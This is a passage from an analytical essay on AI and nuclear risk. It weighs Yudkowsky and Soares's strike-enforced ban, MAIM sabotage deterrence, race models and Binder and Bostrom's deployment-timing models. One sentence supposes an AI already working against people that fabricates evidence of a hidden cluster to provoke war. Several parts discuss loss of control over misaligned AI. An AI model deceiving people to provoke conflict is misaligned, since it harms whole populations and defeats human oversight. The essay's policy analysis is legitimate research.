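Critics ask how American leaders would respond if the roles were reversed and China's leader told Washington to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face air strikes on Silicon Valley. They would probably treat the threat as a bluff. They would also fear that giving in would invite further demands, so they might disperse their data centres and speed up AI research to find a defence. In the formula, *s* would be negative, and the threat would have made both dangers worse.

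Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a government that understood the danger would want the ban for its own sake. They accept that a reckless state might defy it if its leaders thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think these odds are badly wrong, but many well-informed people give estimates much closer to these odds than to near-certain doom. Their reply applies best to governments that would comply without a threat. If a government disagrees about the danger, the threat's success depends on whether that government believes the coalition would let its own cities be destroyed to stop a computing project.

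A threat to risk nuclear war would be especially hard to believe as a response to an early violation. The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that is already public, took about four times that many. Few presidents would risk a nuclear war to prevent another model of that size, so a state could exceed the limit in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. By the time a project looked dangerous enough to justify a strike, it might be close to finished.

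The historical precedents do not settle the question. Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, and the book's supplement cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed it, or North Korea, which left it, from building them. Yudkowsky and Soares say the world could not allow such failures with superintelligence, but the failures also suggest that governments are reluctant to use force to prevent proliferation.

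Data centres have since been attacked for other reasons. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that a third commercial centre was hit in Bahrain. The attacks show that such buildings are vulnerable even to fairly cheap weapons, but they provide little evidence of how China or the United States would respond to a strike on its own territory.

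### Whether strikes would drive projects into hiding

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* that a government expecting air strikes could hide its chips inside a mountain more easily than it could hide their power supply. A centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and its transmission lines are usually above ground. They estimate that the diesel generators at Cheyenne Mountain, an American command bunker, could run about 10,000 advanced chips on roughly one tanker of fuel a day. A centre with 200,000 chips would need 20 tankers a day, which spies or satellites would probably notice.

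They state that their answer holds only while the most advanced models need more than 100,000 chips. If the computation needed keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years, or roughly one Cheyenne Mountain. The plan therefore has to stop research too. But satellites can't detect a researcher improving an algorithm, and bombing a data centre doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

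The Osirak raid is also a mixed precedent. Yudkowsky argues that without it, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme after the raid.

### Whether the policy invites the war it accepts

*The end is nigh*, The Spectator's review of the book, objects that the plan would have a huge chance of starting a global nuclear war, "saving AI the job". Vice argued similarly in 2023 that neither China nor the United States would tolerate an air strike on a data centre in its heartland. The objection has become stronger as armed forces have adopted AI. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's push to use AI could make data centres across the United States legitimate military targets. If a centre also served a country's armed forces, that country's leaders might mistake a strike on it for the start of a wider attack, perhaps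 even a counterforce strike, and have only minutes to decide how to respond.

Yudkowsky answers that clear warnings prevent wars, because countries stumble into them when they misjudge what others will fight over. Warnings help with that kind of mistake, but they help less when governments disagree about the facts, such as whether a hidden cluster exists. Someone who wanted a war, including an AI already working against people, could fabricate evidence of such a cluster. The treaty's inspectors could expose the fraud in a member state, but a country that never joined might refuse to let them in.

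Another objection is moral, because the coalition would bomb even a poor country that had signed nothing and was training a large model to find a cure for a local disease. Yudkowsky replies that every law ultimately rests on force, and that he stated this consequence openly so that people could argue about whether it was acceptable. His openness makes the proposal easier to judge, but it doesn't justify the coalition's authority over a country that never accepted the law.

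Supporters can fairly point out that governments already risk nuclear war for much smaller aims. The United States promises to defend its NATO allies against Russia, and Western countries have armed Ukraine despite Russian nuclear threats. If a government will run that risk for an ally's territory, it seems odd to refuse any risk to prevent human extinction. This rebuts the claim that accepting any nuclear risk is madness. But enforcing an AI ban against a nuclear power differs from these cases because the coalition would have to bomb that power's territory first. The NATO promise is meant to deter Russia from starting a war, and the countries that armed Ukraine avoided attacking Russia with their own forces.

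## The view that the race for AI makes nuclear war more likely

People who hold the third view think the race to build advanced AI makes governments fear that a rival will use AI to dominate them, even if every AI system does exactly what its makers want. A government might attack a data centre because of this fear, whereas Yudkowsky's coalition would attack one to prevent human extinction.

Cotton-Barratt begins by arguing that uncertainty about how AI will affect nuclear risk is itself a reason to worry. Suppose we know only that rapid AI progress will upset the present nuclear balance, and we think it equally likely to divide the yearly risk of nuclear war by ten or to multiply it by ten. If the risk today is 0.5% a year, it would become either 0.05% or 5%, which average about 2.5%, five times today's figure. This is only an illustration, so he turns to theories of why states fight to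 find out which direction is more likely.

### Why rational governments fight

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to agree on a similar outcome without fighting. Suppose two states have an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, and each would lose 0.2 by going to war. Each can expect 0.3 from fighting, so both would do better under any division that gives each more than 0.3. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, identifies three reasons governments sometimes miss such bargains. Cotton-Barratt considers how each would change if AI automated research and made military technology advance much faster.

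One obstacle is that governments cannot always commit to keeping a bargain. They keep many promises today because they will have to deal with each other again, and the other side can punish a breach. A state that got far enough ahead in AI might no longer fear punishment. Its rivals could foresee this and distrust its promises now, even sincere ones. Cotton-Barratt argues that if new weapons favoured the attacker, even a clearly stronger state might strike a weaker one to stop it from developing something destructive.

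Another obstacle is private information. Governments know more about their own strength than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had broken into its computer systems. Both sides might then expect to win. A state with a secret advantage would struggle to correct its rival's mistake, because a small demonstration would give the rival a chance to learn and respond.

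The last obstacle is a prize that the parties cannot divide. Fearon thought this seldom causes wars, and Cotton-Barratt mostly agrees, though he thinks AI could create new cases. Control of a single superintelligence that made decisions for the whole world might be one. Even then, governments could share control by voting on its instructions. Cotton-Barratt recommends working out early how to share power as well as wealth, because many people and institutions want power for its own sake and would not accept money instead.

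He also distinguishes between having no peaceful equilibrium and failing to find one. In an equilibrium, no state could do better by abandoning the arrangement alone. If no peaceful equilibrium exists, at least one nuclear state has no better option than war, perhaps because no promise could protect it from a rival that is about to pull ahead. If one does exist, leaders may still miss it because they misunderstand technology that is changing every few months, make mistakes under stress, or reject a sensible compromise out of national pride.

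Good analysis and wide discussion can help leaders find a settlement only if one exists, so Cotton-Barratt expects failures of understanding to be the easier problem to reduce. A commenter on his essay doubted this, because campaigns to change people's beliefs had done little in pandemics. Cotton-Barratt replied that preventing a nuclear war depends on a few decision-makers, who are probably easier to persuade than the general public.

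### When a preventive attack would pay

A hypothetical example shows how the commitment problem could lead to a preventive attack. Two states dispute stakes worth 1. By attacking now, one state would win half the stakes but lose 0.2 in the fighting, leaving it with 0.3. Its leaders expect to keep only 0.1 once their rival has advanced AI, so attacking is better than waiting. Both states would be better off without a war if the rival promised to leave them 0.4 and kept its word, but nothing would force it to do so once it was stronger.

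Now suppose nuclear retaliation would lower the attacker's payoff by another 10, ten times the value of everything in dispute. If retaliation is certain, attacking is worth −9.7, and the leaders do far better by accepting a tenth of the stakes. Even losing all of the stakes would be better, since it would leave them with 0. Deterrence can therefore restrain a state that is falling behind as well as one that hopes for conquest. The Soviet Union lost most of its power between 1989 and 1991 without attacking the United States.

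This restraint fails if the leaders expect their country to be destroyed anyway. Waiting would then be as bad for them as nuclear retaliation, and an attack would offer some chance of a better result.

| What the leaders expect | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional war now, or a tenth of the stakes later | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Certain nuclear retaliation now, or a tenth of the stakes later | −9.7 | 0.1 |
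| Certain nuclear retaliation now, or certain destruction later | −9.7 | −10 |
| A 20% chance of nuclear retaliation now, or certain destruction later | −1.7 | −10 |

The leaders can have reason to attack even if they are not certain the rival would destroy them. If they think an attack carries a 20% chance of nuclear retaliation, attacking is the better choice once they believe the rival is more than about 18% likely to destroy them later. If they expect only to lose influence and keep a tenth of the stakes, attacking is the better choice only when the chance of nuclear retaliation is below 2%. Planners might estimate, perhaps wrongly, that sabotage or a strike on one remote data centre carries a risk that low.

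A government sure it could retaliate after a first strike would have little reason to expect destruction, so this view depends heavily on whether AI could disarm a nuclear state. Fearon himself thinks countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from doing so. Rendall and colleagues reply that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues also give several reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. It is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's research while that research looks harmless. For this last point, they cite a 2025 working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, published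 by the research organisation RAND.

These doubts are reasonable for now, but they would weaken as AI improved. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress keeps accelerating. Leaders who had long dismissed the subject would then have only weeks to judge it. They might have no agreed rules with their rivals and little idea of how much warning time was left.

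### The route through Taiwan

A race for AI could also cause a war even if no one attacked a data centre. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Beijing claims the island, and the United States might defend it. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

The race for AI makes Taiwan more valuable to both the United States and China. If American leaders believe AI will decide the military balance, they have more reason to fight for the island's chip factories. If Chinese leaders believe this too and can't buy the best chips, they may gain from a blockade or an invasion even if it ruins the factories, because the United States would lose its supply. Losing the factories would also hurt China and probably the world economy, so Beijing would still have strong reasons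 to hold back. Those reasons would be weaker if its leaders thought the United States was close to a permanent advantage.

A war over Taiwan requires less unusual beliefs than an attack over superintelligence does. Leaders need only think that advanced chips matter a great deal, and many already do. Doubts that a nuclear power would go to war over a research project also apply less here, because Taiwan's status was in dispute long before anyone wanted its chips for AI. Once American and Chinese forces were fighting, either side could fear for its nuclear forces or their communications, and the war could become nuclear even if neither government intended it.

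### Deterring the race by threatening sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed in 2025 that states could use the fear of falling behind to restrain the race. They expected states to threaten any rival project that seemed likely to lead to dominance, either by the rival or by an AI it could not control. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

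The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the standoff between states whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. Here, though, a government would threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeded, rather than to retaliate after an attack. If the threat works, neither side tries to build a dominant system, because each expects that trying would waste its investment and perhaps start a military conflict.

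A state carrying out the threat could begin with covert operations that damage a training run, perhaps without the developer knowing why the model performed badly. It could then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present as a last resort. According to IAPS, the targets could include the energy infrastructure that powers the computers.

For this to work, each government must see roughly how far its rival has got, and early enough to act. The main assumption, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, is that at some level of progress outsiders can both detect a dangerous project and stop it in time. Each government must also know that the other is watching and able to interfere, because a state that thinks its project is invisible or invulnerable has no reason to stop. Finally, both must have a similar idea of what goes too far. If Washington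 thinks a training run is routine and Beijing thinks it is a bid for domination, Washington may continue without realising that it is risking an attack.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain how the standoff could escalate. AI developers have good reasons to improve their security, and they may use AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, only missile strikes remain. A government could then wrongly believe that a rival was training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival had started hiding its work. It would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power on poor evidence and letting its own threat lose credibility.

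Better security would thus remove the least dangerous ways of enforcing MAIM. It is hard to argue against, though, because it would also protect AI models from thieves and terrorists. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks may never have been reliable, since they have seldom done severe, targeted damage even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces.

They also doubt that sabotage could stop AI permanently, since better algorithms and chips would make it less effective over time, just as they would weaken a cap on computing power. Developers might also learn to train models on computers spread over many places. The standoff could still give governments time, which would be valuable if they used it to improve safety methods and negotiate an agreement. If they did not, they would later face the same rivalry with less ability to see or stop each other's projects.

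Other critics doubt the whole idea of mutual sabotage. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reject it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite that essay, MIRI's analysis and a commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND for further reasons why the standoff may be unstable.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. Capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the useful task is to find measures that make those threats less dangerous. This is a good answer to critics who treat MAIM as a policy that governments could decline.

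But the reply does not show that the threats would work. A state under strong pressure to sabotage a rival might fail, or might succeed and provoke a war. The reply also strengthens the case that the race is dangerous, because it assumes that a state nearing dominance would give nuclear-armed rivals a reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether MAIM or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation. They favor more research on deterrence, especially for emergencies in which an AI catastrophe or a rival's domination seems close, but they put more hope in international agreements.

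### A race that fear of disaster does not slow

Fear of catastrophe restrains nuclear states, so it might seem that fear of an AI catastrophe would restrain AI developers. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might not. In his model, two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task people can. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI is aligned, and in the simplest case the first state to deploy it wins a prize worth *V* and the other gets nothing. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*, whichever of them caused it. The expected results are:

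First to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

The other state: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The loss from the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. A state would need a much larger prize, greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, to prefer deployment to a world in which nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each state prefers to deploy first even though it expects to be worse off than if neither had deployed.

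Suppose, to take invented figures, that deployment costs 1, the prize is worth 3, the AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and a disaster would do 10 units of harm to each state. The first state to deploy expects 2.4 − 2 − 1 = −0.6, and the other expects −2. Both would get 0 if neither deployed, but each does 1.4 better by deploying first than by letting the other do so. If the harm to each state is 100, the results are −18.6 and −20, and the advantage of going first is still 1.4. The suicide region also grows, from prizes worth between 1.25 and 3.75 to prizes worth between 1.25 and 26.25.

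Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival is also deterred. A state deciding whether to strike therefore compares a possible disaster with continued peace, and a worse disaster makes it less willing to strike.

The result depends on his assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If a state instead thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will deploy while it waits, its expected loss from disaster if it waits is only *q*(1 − *π*)*D*, and *D* no longer cancels out of the comparison. With the figures above and *D* = 10, going first is worthwhile only if *q* is above 30%. With *D* = 100, *q* must be above 93%. A worse disaster therefore restrains the race unless each state is almost certain that the other will deploy anyway.

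Tan defends the assumption by saying that he is describing a race already under way, where each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. He contrasts his work with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which describes the choice before a race begins. In that model, mutual caution can be stable if the danger from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan's result is therefore a good account of how bad a race could become once both sides think it unstoppable, but it can't show that a race is unstoppable, because he assumes that.

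The race gets worse if each state thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a government gives its own system an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's 70%. Deploying first then seems to reduce the risk of disaster by ten percentage points. That reduction prevents 1 unit of expected harm if the disaster would do 10 units of harm, and 10 units if it would do 100. So the worse a government thinks a disaster from misaligned AI would be, the more reason it has to hurry. Both governments can reason this way, though they cannot both be right about whose system is safer.

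Sharing the prize would help. If the loser could count on 40% of it, the states in the example with a disaster cost of 10 would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both of them together. This supports Cotton-Barratt's proposal to share power, but only if the winner could not break its promise to share. Tan also thinks inspections could calm the early stages of the race by showing each side that the other was years from success. But near the end, inspections could show a lagging state that it was about to lose, and it might deploy an unsafe system at once.

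The states in Tan's model can only deploy or wait, but real states can also attack. As in the example of preventive attack, a state that expected a payoff of −20 from its rival's deployment would prefer a war with a payoff of −10, provided the war reliably prevented the deployment.

### Whether racing is in a state's interest

Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still argue that a country must race because its rival will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer them on grounds of national self-interest. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might give and change two of them. The payoffs are numbers that only rank the outcomes from worst to best.

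| | Payoffs for a supporter of racing | After their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One state races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both states race | 2 each | 1 each |

On this view, a race between two states to develop advanced AI is less worthwhile because it makes several catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war. The race would leave less time to calm crises and negotiate limits. It would also speed up the development of weapons that can damage a rival without crossing an obvious nuclear threshold. For example, swarms of cheap autonomous drones might attack radars and command posts, and the government under attack might threaten nuclear retaliation to stop them.

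Racing alone offers a smaller prize because a lead in AI may not bring domination. An AI that could overwhelm today's armed forces might fail against a rival whose AI is only slightly behind. To dominate, a state might need AI at capability level 30 while its rival's was at level 15, and the rival could prevent such a gap by stealing the leading model or sabotaging its development.

They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. This is true only if a dominant strategy must be strictly better than the alternative in every case. With their revised payoffs, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, with a payoff of 1 rather than 0. A cautious government that looked only at these payoffs could still race. Their case therefore depends on two further claims, that restraint makes the rival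 less likely to race and that cooperation brings its own benefits. Both are plausible, but a government would need some evidence for them before relying on its rival's restraint.

If governments share these doubts about domination, preventive war also becomes less likely, because a rival has less reason to attack when a lead in AI would bring only modest advantages. The danger is greatest when many people believe that the winner will rule the world, whether or not they are right.

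In their later paper with Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three kinds of danger in racing: a country that races may lose, cause a war, or help create AI that nobody controls. International relations scholars know the first two from earlier arms races. Loss of control is new, and a race would make it more likely by encouraging countries to hurry and to keep secrets from each other.

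Aschenbrenner reached the opposite conclusion in his 2024 essays on AI. He wanted the United States to build a large lead over China and, if necessary, use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this could work only if China did nothing as the lead grew, which he seems to assume, along with Washington's ability to intimidate or disarm Beijing later without unacceptable losses. A lead of three years rather than three months would give American researchers more time, but it would also give Chinese leaders more reason to fear permanent defeat and more time to act on that fear. A longer lead could therefore increase the danger of war even as it reduces the danger of a hurried deployment.

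Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is now trying to win such a race. They point out that the United States has loosened some controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a government fully committed to racing would be unlikely to do. They recommend that the two countries work together on AI safety research, because such cooperation might succeed even if more ambitious treaties fail. Whoever deployed superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it.

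Such research would lower the risk of losing control of the AI, but it might do little to prevent a war over who controls it. Chinese leaders who feared an obedient American superintelligence would not feel safer if American engineers got better at making it obey. They would still need a reason to believe the United States would not use it against them.

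## How much AI risk the nuclear danger could justify

If an aligned superintelligence could end the danger of nuclear war, it would be worth taking some risk to get one. In 2021 Binder proposed a model, which Bostrom calls minimalist, for working out how much. The model compares the background risk that builds up while people wait with the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence.

### The best date to deploy

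The model assumes that people can deploy superintelligence whenever they choose. Until they do, humanity faces a background hazard *h*, the yearly probability of catastrophe from any cause other than that deployment. A safe system ends all further danger, an unsafe one kills everyone, and the only aim is to maximize the chance of the good outcome.

Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that humanity survives to date *t*, and *A*(*t*) the chance that AI would be safe if people deployed it then. The chance of a good outcome is

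*W*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) × *A*(*t*).

Another year of waiting shrinks *S* by the proportion *h* and raises *A* by whatever safety researchers achieve in that year. If their work raises the chance of safe AI from 80% to 82%, that is a proportional gain of 2.5%, and the year was worth waiting as long as the background hazard was below 2.5%. In calculus, *W*′/*W* = *A*′/*A* − *h*. If safety gains slow down over time, the best date is the one at which

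*A*′/*A* = *h*.

To find the largest acceptable risk, we need to know how fast AI becomes safer. Suppose the deployment risk *r* = 1 − *A* falls at a steady rate *k* a year. Then *A*′ = *kr*, the condition becomes *kr*/(1 − *r*) = *h*, and the risk at the best date is

*r*\* = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

If *k* is 0.1 and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, *r*\* is about 1%. At that point, another year of research would remove a tenth of the remaining 1%, or 0.1 percentage points, which is as much risk as the year of exposure would add. The initial risk from AI does not affect *r*\*, only how long people should wait, which would be about 30 years if the risk began at 20%.

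### The survival of a state and of humanity

The hazard in this model is the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, whereas most estimates of nuclear risk give the chance of a war. A commenter on Bostrom's paper put the danger from nuclear war and similar disasters at perhaps 1% a year, but expected such a war to set humanity back a hundred or a thousand years rather than end it.

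As an illustration, if the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and 2% of such wars would be terminal for humanity, the hazard is 0.02% a year. The largest acceptable AI risk is then about 0.2%. The 2% is a placeholder, because nobody knows how well survivors would recover.

A government may care more about its own survival. If it expects any nuclear war to destroy it, its hazard is the full 1% a year, and it would accept an AI risk of about 9%. All the hazards in this table are illustrative, and *k* is 0.1 throughout.

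| Whose survival counts | Hazard per year | Largest acceptable AI risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, counting only nuclear war | 0.02% | 0.2% | 46 years |
| Humanity, counting all background dangers | 0.1% | 1% | 30 years |
| A government that expects war to destroy it | 1% | 9% | 8 years |

By its own standard, the government in the last row is right to deploy after 8 years, which gives it about an 84% chance of a good outcome, compared with 73% if it waits for 30. But if humanity's hazard is 0.1% a year, deploying after 8 years instead of 30 would lower humanity's chance from about 96% to 90%.

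This gap can make safety research backfire, an effect known as risk compensation. Suppose a new technique cuts a system's risk from 12% to 7%. The frightened government would then be willing to deploy it, even though the risk is still far too high for humanity. But if the government would have deployed at 9% a few years later anyway, the technique has helped. It does harm only if something else, such as a treaty, would have made the government wait until the risk was much lower.

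Fear of a rival could push the acceptable risk far higher. Suppose the same government also sees a 10% yearly chance that a rival will deploy first, and considers that as bad as its own destruction. Waiting would then carry a risk of about 11% a year, and the government would accept an AI risk of about 52%. In Tan's model of the race, too, AI becomes safer the longer developers work on safety, and deploying with no testing almost guarantees misalignment. States can know this and still hurry because each fears the other will deploy first. Humanity as a whole has no such reason to hurry, since it gains nothing when one state's unsafe AI arrives before another's.

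### How quickly waiting makes AI safer

The acceptable risk also depends heavily on *k*, and the value of 0.1 is only a guess. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan builds a scenario from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a laboratory that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the hazard from its models about every 2.9 months. Gan's hazard is a monthly rate, so it does not translate exactly into a single deployment risk. If deployment risk did fall that fast, *k* would be about 2.9, and the government with a 1% hazard should accept an AI risk of only about 0.3%, compared with 50% if *k* were 0.01.

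The model implies that people should take a larger gamble when safety research achieves less, because it assumes the background hazard never goes away. If the hazard stays above some fixed level forever, humanity will eventually perish without AI, so even a very dangerous system offers better odds. This is the logic of Macias's "gamble for resurrection", and it fails if the hazard can decline. In the earlier example of a risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance that a war ever happens is about 18%. Even if any such war would end humanity, it would be better never to deploy AI than to deploy a system with a risk above 18%.

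There are also ways to make AI safer without waiting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from the development of stronger models. Taking it from customers does not delay any new capability. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, doing this early lowers the chance to 51%. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements, but the reduction would not require any extra time exposed to the risk of nuclear war.

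A slowdown means living longer with AI systems that already exist. Gan treats the danger from a model in use as a state risk, and the danger from each advance to a stronger model as a transition risk that depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. In Binder's terms, the danger from models in use is part of the background hazard. The more dangerous those models are, the stronger the case for finishing the transition quickly, or for halting before such models exist.

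### When the approach to AI brings its own danger of war

So far the nuclear danger has been independent of AI. People who think the race makes war more likely would add a further chance, *c*, that a terminal war breaks out as someone gets close to superintelligence. The chance of a good outcome is then

*W*(*t*) = (1 − *c*) × *S*(*t*) × *A*(*t*).

If *c* is the same whenever the approach happens, it lowers the value of every date by the same proportion, so the best date stays the same. With a *c* of 20%, the frightened government would still deploy after about 8 years, but its chance of a good outcome would fall from 84% to 67%. A fixed danger of this kind therefore matters for whether to approach superintelligence at all, but not for when to do so.

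The timing changes if waiting reduces *c*, perhaps because governments use the time to agree on inspections or on sharing control of the system. The reduction is then a second benefit of delay, and the best date satisfies

*A*′/*A* + (−*c*′)/(1 − *c*) = *h*.

If *c* starts at 20% and falls by about 5% of its value each year, the government's best date moves from about 8 years away to about 15, and the largest AI risk it should accept falls from 9% to about 4.5%. Even if its AI were already perfectly safe, it should wait more than three years for the danger of war to subside. If delay instead makes war more likely, for example because one state's lead keeps growing and frightens its rivals more each year, the best date comes earlier.

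The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers could learn much more from the real system than from its weaker predecessors. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, and only 5% a year for the five years after that. But he also warns that AI close to this level could raise the geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war. Rivals may therefore have the most reason to attack while safety research is progressing fastest.

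In the same scenario, with an initial AI risk of 20%, Bostrom finds that the best pause shrinks from 1.3 years to less than seven months if near-AGI systems double the death rate during the pause. But that is a severe assumption, since doubling the death rate would take something like a 5% yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. An agreed pause would also frighten rivals less than a pause by the leader alone. Bostrom mentions that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

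### When success leaves the arsenals in place

Binder's model assumes that a safe superintelligence removes the whole background hazard. The nine nuclear-armed governments might not let it. Suppose that success removes only a share *u* of the hazard, and that people want to survive until some distant date *T*. Their chance of doing so is

*e*^(−*ht*) × *A*(*t*) × *e*^(−(1 − *u*)*h*(*T* − *t*)).

The first factor covers the years before deployment and the last covers the years after it. The danger that would remain in any case is the same whenever they deploy, so it cancels out of the choice of date. What matters is the part that success would remove, and the largest acceptable risk becomes

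*uh*/(*uh* + *k*).

If AI would remove half of the frightened government's 1% hazard, the AI risk the government could accept falls from about 9% to under 5%. If AI would remove none of it, the danger of nuclear war gives the government no reason to accept any AI risk, however likely war is. If an AI system made other states more likely to attack, *u* would be negative, and fear of nuclear war would be a reason to delay the system.

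Reducing the nuclear danger late has a different effect from reducing it only partly. If a safe superintelligence needed ten years to negotiate disarmament, those ten years of danger would follow deployment whenever it happened. The delay would make success less valuable but would not change the best time to deploy.

### Counting only the people now alive

Bostrom reaches a much larger figure in his 2026 paper because he asks a different question. He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist, and asks when superintelligence would increase their life expectancy.

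Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. That is roughly the difference between a life expectancy at birth of 73 and a median age of a little over 30. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching AI at once would kill everyone with probability *x*, people gain on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or

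*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

The 97% figure also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can wait for safer AI, Bostrom's model works much like Binder's, except that the danger of waiting is death from everyday causes instead of extinction. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. If the AI risk falls by 10% a year, his assumptions imply that people should launch once it reaches about 19%. If the risk started at 20%, they would wait about eight months.

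The argument so far has little to do with nuclear war. A hypothetical 1% yearly chance of a war that would kill half of humanity would add 0.5 percentage points to the average person's yearly chance of dying, a fifth of what ordinary causes contribute. The next table adds this risk to Bostrom's model.

| What successful AI removes | Limit if the choice is now or never | Risk at the best launch date |
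|---|---|---|
| Most ordinary mortality, with no nuclear danger in the model | 97.1% | 19% |
| Most ordinary mortality and the nuclear danger | 97.6% | 22% |
| The nuclear danger only | 17% | 4% |

Quoting the 97% limit as the AI risk worth taking to escape nuclear war is a misreading, because including nuclear war raises that limit by only half a point. An AI that could abolish nuclear war but not ageing would justify far less risk. Bostrom's tests support this. In one scenario with a 50% initial risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 when he lets medical progress cut the annual death rate before launch to 1 in 1,400.

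Bostrom's measure gives nuclear war more weight than Binder's does. In discussion under the paper, he listed a big nuclear war among the risks of waiting, because it would devastate people now alive even if humanity later recovered. With the illustrative figures used here, the risk of such a war adds 0.5% a year to each person's chance of dying but only 0.02% a year to the chance that humanity ends.

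### What Bostrom does not claim, and what his critics answer

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He had planned to study which timing would minimise existential risk, but left that for future work. When readers objected to the 97% figure, he replied that it shows where life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, though he thinks it may deserve a place in a more plausible combination of views.

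These disclaimers do not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then disown it as a mere calculation. Häggström thinks Bostrom should answer for choosing to publish this analysis first. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a related complaint under Bostrom's paper, pointing out that it presents the comparison with risky surgery as a plain statement about AI, without the condition that only people now alive count. That is a fair criticism of the presentation, though it does not affect the arithmetic.

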